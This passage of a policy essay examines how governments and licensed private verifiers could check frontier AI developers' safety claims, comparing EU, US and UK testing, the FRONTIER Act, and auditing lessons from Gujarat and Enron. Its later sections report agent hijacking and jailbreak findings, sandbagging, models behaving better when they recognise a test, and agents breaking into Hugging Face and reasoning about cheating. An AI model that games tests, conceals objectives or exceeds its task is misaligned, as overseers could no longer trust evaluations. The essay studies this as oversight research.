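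Documents prove little about what a model can do, because the company wrote them. They are more useful for checking claims about what the company does. For example, the weights would be useless for checking the invented system card sentence "all agentic tests run in an isolated network", but a list of the tests and the gateway's logs could show whether it was true. The Commission could ask for both if it could show that it needed them to assess compliance. The Energy Department would have more trouble getting them, because the Hawley–Blumenthal list covers the AI system and very little of the company's own conduct.

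The Commission's AI Office runs evaluations under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can start one if the documents are not enough to determine whether a provider complies, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic risk evaluation by sending a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation.

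The Commission can request access through an API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. Presumably the Commission would argue that this phrase covers them and a company would disagree. The Commission might do better to ask for API access to a version without safeguards, which would answer the question about pathogens without the company handing over the weights.

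The European system's main weakness is that it may act late. The Act governs models that companies place on the European market, and no company has to wait for a government test before doing so. Collecting documents, consulting the board and arranging access all take time, and people may be using a dangerous model in the meantime. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On the other hand, the Commission can save its testers for doubtful cases, whereas the Energy Department would have to deal with every model above the threshold.

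### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

CAISI is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British technology ministry. Companies have cooperated with both, partly because they get free expert testing.

In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The testers built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts the model completed the whole attack three times. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no defenders watching it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

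The institute examined how far a model could carry an attack without help, rather than checking a particular claim in Anthropic's system card. Its findings supported Anthropic's reason for restricting the model. The institute could easily agree with Anthropic, because a company that has just called its model dangerous is not embarrassed when a government finds the same thing. Evaluating a model that its developer had called safe would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

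In May 2026 CAISI reported the results of benchmark tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in fields including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. These findings are useful to a government worried about competition with China, but they provide very little evidence about whether any developer's safety claim is true. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests, because anyone can download the model's weights.

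An earlier case comes closer to checking a safeguard claim. In September 2025 OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer. CAISI had found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and let an outsider take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The test led to a better product, but the public account of it came from OpenAI, whose product had failed the test.

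### Staff, money and secrets

CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, which is evidence against the common objection that governments lack the expertise for this work. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is stronger evidence, because it covers many systems. The institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

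A government team that reports such times gives readers a way to judge claims like Anthropic's that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak.

The objection applies more strongly to governments that have not paid for such a team. The British institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times what either government pays. The European AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025 for all of its work, not only model testing.

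The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the American problem worse. It would give the department 90 days to build a program for every model above the threshold but, as Chemical Facility Security News points out, no new funding. The question of more money is left to a plan that the department would send Congress later. Blackburn's draft at least has a section headed "Expansion of authority to hire critical technical experts". Without people and money, compulsory testing could give a company an official report, based on a shallow test, that it could use to defend its claims.

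Governments' classified knowledge has already proved useful. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has helped Anthropic develop a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. CAISI can draw on the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies through a joint task force, and the British institute works with Britain's security services. The European Commission has less classified knowledge to draw on because the member states hold most of it.

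Secrecy also makes the result harder to use. A government may be able to say that a nuclear claim is false but not why, which would make the accusation hard for the developer to answer and for a court to judge.

### Whether an adviser can also police

CAISI and the British institute depend on the companies they test for the early access to models that makes their work useful. A company can withdraw that access if they publish too many embarrassing results. Some critics conclude that a body that advises developers cannot police them.

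The plans to give CAISI a permanent legal basis are the clearest evidence for this. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators reintroduced in February 2026 with support from industry and advocacy groups. The bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary guidance and performance benchmarks. It would also draw on the Energy Department's laboratories to create testbeds (facilities for testing AI systems).

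Under Blackburn's draft, CAISI would assess models using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and would gain no new enforcement authority. The testbeds would give priority to security weaknesses, including autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, with classified facilities if necessary. Developers could volunteer their models for a test program, but nothing in the testbed section would require anyone to disclose information. The agencies would have to judge the program by how well it encouraged collaboration and partnerships, but would not have to count the dangers it found or the false claims it corrected. An official who wanted a good review would therefore have reason to keep the companies happy.

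The confidentiality rule is a bigger problem for enforcement. Under the draft, only CAISI and the company could see material the company had volunteered and marked confidential, though CAISI could share aggregated findings with identifying details removed. If CAISI staff found in a company's confidential logs that a published claim was false, they could tell the company, but they apparently could not give the logs, which would be the best evidence in the case, to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general.

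Letting CAISI pass on such evidence would fix this, but a company with something to hide would then stop volunteering. That problem comes more from voluntary access than from giving advice. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would recommend ways to contain a dangerous system, and the developer would still face a fine if it refused to cooperate. One agency can both advise and compel, as long as the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the findings.

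## Private verifiers licensed by the government

The leading federal proposal would leave most of the checking to private firms. Officials would license these firms as independent verification organizations (IVOs), read their reports and revoke the licence of any firm that did poor work. Private firms can offer higher salaries than a government institute can, and a statute would give them access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad result. But the developer would choose and pay the firm that checks it.

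### The bill's route through Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered topics ranging from frontier models to teacher training grants, and it already included IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two representatives split it up.

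The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action in early September. The June draft also contained whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has none. Their absence may make verifiers' work harder, because an employee can often tell an auditor where to look.

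Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, but the sponsors later disagreed on the text. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. The revision would expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and preserve stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unavailable on November 29.

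The details below therefore come from the July text of the U.S. House bill. That bill will probably expire with this Congress, but proposals for compulsory outside checks are likely to continue. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

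### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a developer has all the duties of the lower tiers and must also retain an IVO.

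As under the state laws, a capable company with little revenue is exempt from most duties. A laboratory that spent $15 billion and sold nothing would not need a framework, an auditor or an IVO. One real company, Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without putting a product on sale.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires her to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these would normally be a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

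### The annual compliance audit

The auditor of a large developer would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework, and would describe and explain any material deviations. It would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had the power to carry it out. The first audit would be due a year after enactment for a company that already qualified as large.

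This auditor does not need a government licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment conditional on the audit's result. The auditor has access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

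The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible when the auditor is working near model weights that could be stolen, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes a year later. The company would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under this section, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy, but the Attorney General, who might have to sue over the auditor's findings, would receive only the redacted one.

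### What an IVO would do

An IVO would make an adequacy assessment, judging whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and protections kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The assessment would include the risk from models that only the company's own staff use, which the transparency reports do not cover.

The IVO would have access on request to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The company could impose only reasonable security rules that were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report to the government.

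The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. This would prevent the company from withholding an unfavorable report, though it could still argue over an earlier draft. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the IVO would give a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. By day 30, the company would have to send the Under Secretary that opinion with a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

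Between reports, an IVO that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made that determination, so an IVO that strongly suspected such a risk but had not yet reached a conclusion would have no deadline.

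The July bill is weak on findings that fall well short of an emergency, as most bad findings would. Suppose an IVO finds that a filter for questions about pathogens is easy to defeat and recommends a better one. The company replies that it will study the matter, and the IVO signs an opinion calling this reply inadequate. The company has met its deadlines and apparently owes no penalty. The bill penalises companies that fail to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its report, but does not expressly require them to fix what the IVO finds. One line on rulemaking mentions "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is part of the rules for verifiers, and the penalty clause does not refer to it.

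Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, noticed this on the day the sponsors introduced the bill. It praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's November revision, with its power to order corrections, seems to be a response to such criticism.

There is also no deadline for licensing the first IVO. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. But the duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after she licensed one with the capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

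### How much risk is acceptable

The IVO would measure companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. On a simple reading, a model passes if

B > p × H,

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

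A hypothetical example shows how lenient this could be. A model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year. At about $13 million per life, close to the figure American regulators use when weighing the cost of safety rules, this comes to $1.3 billion a year, so the model passes easily.

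Suppose that a $10 million filter would halve the risk. It would save 50 lives a year on average, worth about $650 million, and a court applying the ordinary American negligence standard would probably expect the company to install it. The bill's definition would not require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. A very profitable model could therefore pass with weaker protections than a less useful one that was equally dangerous.

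The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a benefit. If a rival sells a safer model that does the same work, society gains little from the dangerous one, but its developer could still claim the full value of the work as an anticipated benefit. Nobody knows p precisely, so two honest IVOs' estimates of it could differ by a factor of a hundred.

A benefit test is still defensible. Congress would find it very hard to agree on a maximum probability of catastrophe, and a rule that ignored benefits might keep a model that speeds up drug development off the market because of a tiny risk. The reference to magnitude might also let an IVO give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The Under Secretary could settle some of these questions in her minimum requirements for assessments. The most useful requirement would be that companies adopt any protection that costs much less than the harm it prevents,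 though a developer would probably argue in court that this exceeded the statutory definition.

### Gaining and losing a licence

An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Since each applicant would propose its own methods, two developers could face quite different examinations.

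She would also have to find that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It is hard to see how a verifier could demonstrate independence in the ordinary sense if its income came from AI companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Only some of these would be large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO that lost one client might have to dismiss a third of its staff.

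Presumably the regulations would allow ordinary fees but forbid investments and side contracts. They would have to require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Strangely, the bill bans payment that depends on the result only in its section on compliance auditors. It leaves the matter to the regulations for IVOs, even though their judgement allows more room for favours.

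The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if she found that the IVO's plan was misleading, that the IVO had seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or that its methods had become obsolete. She would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified fell below the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the company failed to make. This exception gives the IVO an incentive to report problems in writing, but an IVO could also protect itself by listing so many minor weaknesses in every report that the serious ones are hard to find.

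Apart from revocation, a careless IVO would face few consequences. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, not for property loss, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply only to developers. Some immunity is probably necessary, because few insurers would cover a small firm against a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill protects IVOs against nearly every claim, which makes revocation very important.

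Qualified verifiers may also be scarce. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His own bill, introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency review covered models before release. He has a point about clearances, which the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules do not mention. An IVO without clearances could examine a company's tests for nuclear or biological risks but could not compare those tests with classified information about real threats. Capacity would be easier to add, although that would take time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their ability to meet demand and their independence.

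### Other designs

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their frontier safeguards, beginning in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the law. Their involvement does not make it a bad law. Sam Liccardo, a California congressman quoted by Saxena, said third-party auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But companies have an interest in which kind of audit a legislature chooses, and a compliance audit leaves them in control of the standard.

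California legislators introduced two bills on outside assessment in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. Fathom backed the bill, and the FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking a licence closely resemble the bill's. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

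Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a more explicit bargain with developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, and developers could choose whether to seek certification from one. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for harm) over other people's misuse of their models. If a private body did its job badly, the commission could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

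Ball's plan therefore gives a developer a reason to avoid a sloppy certifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company whose IVO lost its licence would only have to hire another. But Ball's incentive leaves victims unable to sue, and it gives a developer that thinks lawsuits unlikely little reason to join.

Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 relies on registered evaluators. Registration is usually a lighter requirement than a licence, because officials learn who is doing the work but don't necessarily have to approve the methods.

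Developers can also give outside evaluators access without waiting for a statute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present every day may notice things that a scheduled visitor would miss, but the company can ask them to leave unless a contract or a law prevents it.

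In the table, the California entries follow the bills' 2025 texts.

| Design | Form | Outside checker | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Auditor for large developers, plus a licensed IVO for very large ones | Checks both compliance and adequacy |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Independent auditor | Annual compliance audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State bill | Private body designated by the state | Certification would give a defence in injury suits |
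| California AB 1405 | State bill | Auditor enrolled with the state | Would regulate auditors' conduct |
| Anthropic's draft of October 2026 | Draft federal bill | Registered evaluator | Uses registration |
| Ball's proposal | Policy paper | Licensed private body | Developers opt in for protection from tort suits |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Third-party evaluator inside the company | Depends on the company's continued consent |

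### What happened when polluters hired their own auditors

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. High-polluting plants there had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative to this arrangement with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

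Their sample contained 473 plants, a random half of which followed new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers then did "back-checks", repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution there too, to compare it with the auditors' reports.

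Under the old system, many reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

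The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. Pollution is also much easier to audit than catastrophic risk. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the two readings, while two IVOs may reasonably disagree about a safeguard. This makes the result more worrying for AI, because auditors who misreported a number that anyone with a probe could check would presumably find it easier to distort a professional judgement.

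### Which reforms the AI proposals adopt

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would "retain" both its auditor and its IVO rather than have them randomly assigned, and nothing in the bill limits its freedom to replace either with a more agreeable one. Random assignment would be less useful here than in Gujarat if only two or three IVOs existed, and an IVO that had spent six months learning a company's systems should not have to leave at once. The Under Secretary could instead assign an IVO for a fixed term of, say, three years, during which the company could not dismiss it.

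The bill also doesn't create a common fund to pay the auditors. It charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the registration scheme. In American banking, by contrast, national banks pay assessments to their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which uses the money to employ its own examiners, so a bank can't reward a lenient examiner by renewing a contract. Congress could charge AI companies a similar levy and have the government pay the IVOs.

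The bill partly provides for back-checks. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording seems to let her use a different IVO. But she would have to decide to order each one. In Gujarat, auditors knew that an engineer might repeat any of their readings, even if they were friendly with the regulator.

Ball's plan lets the developer choose its certifier. The commission would supervise the private bodies, but this would resemble a back-check only if its staff repeat some of the tests, rather than just read reports. SB 813's 2025 text also let developers choose among the designated bodies, and AB 1405's complaints channel would catch only misconduct that somebody noticed. The registration in Anthropic's draft and the independence rules in Illinois do not by themselves change who picks or pays the auditor. Embedded evaluators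 could have protected terms and an outside source of pay, but the September 2026 pledges did not bind the companies to either.

### The lesson from financial auditing

American companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

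Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It let companies keep paying their auditors but required a committee of independent directors to do the hiring. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. Most importantly for AI, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

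The inspectors still found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and many of the accounts may have been correct anyway. But the figure is high for an old profession with detailed standards and clients who keep their books in a common format, advantages that IVOs would not have at first.

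Investors also want accurate accounts and can sue an auditor who misleads them. Nobody has a comparable position under the FRONTIER Act, which gives IVOs near-complete immunity and sets no schedule for inspecting them. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. He is right about the records, because the bill makes companies and IVOs keep the material behind each assessment for five years but does not expressly require a company that dismisses a warning to record its reasons that day.

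### Revocation and competition

Fathom replies to such criticism that rules written into law will always lag behind the technology. It thinks verifiers should compete to develop better methods, and the government should revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The argument is strong when it comes to methods. Legislators could not have written a good test for swarms of hacking agents in 2024, and an IVO that invents one should be free to use it without waiting for a new regulation.

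Competition for clients could weaken verification, because a company may prefer a cheap and lenient verifier to a good one. Many auditors in Gujarat competed by giving factories the results they wanted. Competition would reward accuracy only if outsiders could see which IVOs had missed problems, and redacted reports might not show this. The Under Secretary could help by publishing how often repeat assessments confirmed each IVO's findings.

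Revocation works best when there are many verifiers. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then only four large accounting firms remained. That year prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against one of the four, KPMG, with a deferred prosecution agreement, and many observers thought the fear of being left with three firms had influenced them. An Under Secretary with only two licensed IVOs would have even more reason to hesitate. The bill requires her to revoke a licence once she makes the necessary finding, but she decides whether to make it.

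She would need that threat less if she assigned IVOs to developers herself, paid them from a levy and had a random share of their work repeated. The first two changes would need a few paragraphs of legislation. To repeat the work, the government would still have to hire testers good enough to catch an IVO's mistakes.

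## What a verifier can and cannot establish

A verifier with honest staff and a legal right of access may still be unable to determine whether a safety claim is true. It can check what a company did if the company's records are complete, but it has to use a limited number of tests to predict how a model will behave with millions of users.

### The evidence each claim needs

A single success can refute a developer's claim that its model lacks a capability. If the claim is that the model cannot write a working attack on an up-to-date web browser, anyone who gets it to write one, even through an ordinary account, has disproved it. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the model may have failed only due to poor prompting. The tester needs a version without safeguards, good software tools for the model to use, and preferably permission to fine-tune it, since a little extra training can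 bring out abilities that prompts alone do not.

A verifier also has to consider sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during tests. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers are reliable only if the company is honest. But a developer that gave false ones today might break California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so a verifier should get them in writing.

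To check a safeguard claim, the verifier needs access to the product exactly as customers use it, and the ability to switch off each filter separately to see which one provides the protection. The verifier also needs a list of any customers for whom the company has relaxed the filters.

A verifier needs records and interviews to check claims about process. To check Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, for example, she could draw her own sample from the logs and classify it by hand. Interviews help because an engineer may mention that a required review usually happens after release instead of before.

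A single visit cannot confirm a promise about future conduct. The verifier needs continuous monitoring, dated copies of every version of the safety framework, and a list of all the company's models, including internal ones. If the promise covers only "frontier models", records of the computing power used in training would help the verifier check whether a new model counts as one.

### Four levels of assurance

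Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much access and time the auditor has, and they list what an auditor at each level could still miss.

| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
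| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
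| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in encryption |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for enforcement. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers get. These checks should expose a system card that reports only favourable results, which is probably a more common fault than forgery. An IVO could probably work at AAL-2 with the access that the FRONTIER Act's July text would give it. It would not qualify for AAL-3, which requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

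Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. A company reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier only after spending $10 billion on AI development over three years, and audits at $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that, so money is not the main obstacle. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need monitoring tools that did not exist when the paper came out in January 2026, and the paper suggested early and late 2027 as possible dates for them only if large investments began soon.

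### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a tester sends a model n independent requests for help with a weapon, and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For large n, this is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

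A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. On this evidence, if people then make 100 million such requests, anywhere from zero to 300,000 could succeed. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million, the tester would need about 300 million clean runs.

The wording of a claim is therefore very important. A thousand clean runs are good evidence that a filter fails less than once in a hundred attempts, but poor evidence that it never fails. A single failure in the thousand would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only modestly, to about 0.47%, but it would disprove any claim that the filter always works.

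The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few dozen requests and have a computer reword each one many times. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 ideas, and the model treats all versions of an idea alike, the tester in effect has 50 trials and a bound of about 6%.

Deliberate misuse is a worse problem, because attackers search for wording that works and reuse it, rather than sending a random sample of requests. If one wording in a million gets past a filter, a thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it. But once somebody finds it and posts it online, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it, until the company notices. For safeguards against determined attackers, the number of hours a skilled team needs to get past them is therefore a more useful measure than a failure rate. The British institute's jailbreak times for biological misuse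 are an example of this measure.

### Models that notice the test

A model can make the sample unfair by itself if it behaves better whenever it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones are probably better at this.

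Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the experiments showed that this belief reduced covert behaviour. The training may well have helped, but some of the fall might not carry over to real use.

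A verifier can reduce the problem of models recognizing tests by building tests from real customer sessions and by reading the model's reasoning. If she has the weights, she can also try to suppress the internal signals that appear when the model recognizes a test, and see whether it then behaves worse. She can't do this with only an API, and if the company hides the model's reasoning, she loses her other main source of evidence.

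### Whether behaviour can prove good intentions

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, though laws increasingly call for evidence of both. Verifiers mostly see only what a model does in tests. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so more tests would not distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behaviour is good enough evidence for other claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular dangerous ability.

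Seth and Sankarapu's first premise, about what the laws demand, is weak when applied to the laws that American states have passed. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objective, and a developer can comply by admitting in its risk summary that it does not know. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this by distinguishing what satisfies a law from what a verifier can check. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. Their premise fits the FRONTIER Act better, because an IVO would have to judge whether a model's risk, including the risk that it evades control, was acceptable.

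The premise about identical records is true only if the concealment is perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective. If thorough test programmes would detect such an objective half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would never detect it, the chance remains 10%. The value of the tests depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

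There is some evidence that today's models reveal their misconduct in their written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had discussed in their reasoning how to cheat the test, and that many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Such records would not expose a model that hides its reasoning well, and nobody should assume that later models will reveal as much.

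Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is deceptive. They cite experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which such a probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers could measure this because they knew which answers were deceptive. Deception that arises in some other way might look different inside the model. A 1% false alarm rate would also produce a million false alarms in 100 million honest answers, so a verifier could use the probe to decide what to investigate but not to accuse a company.

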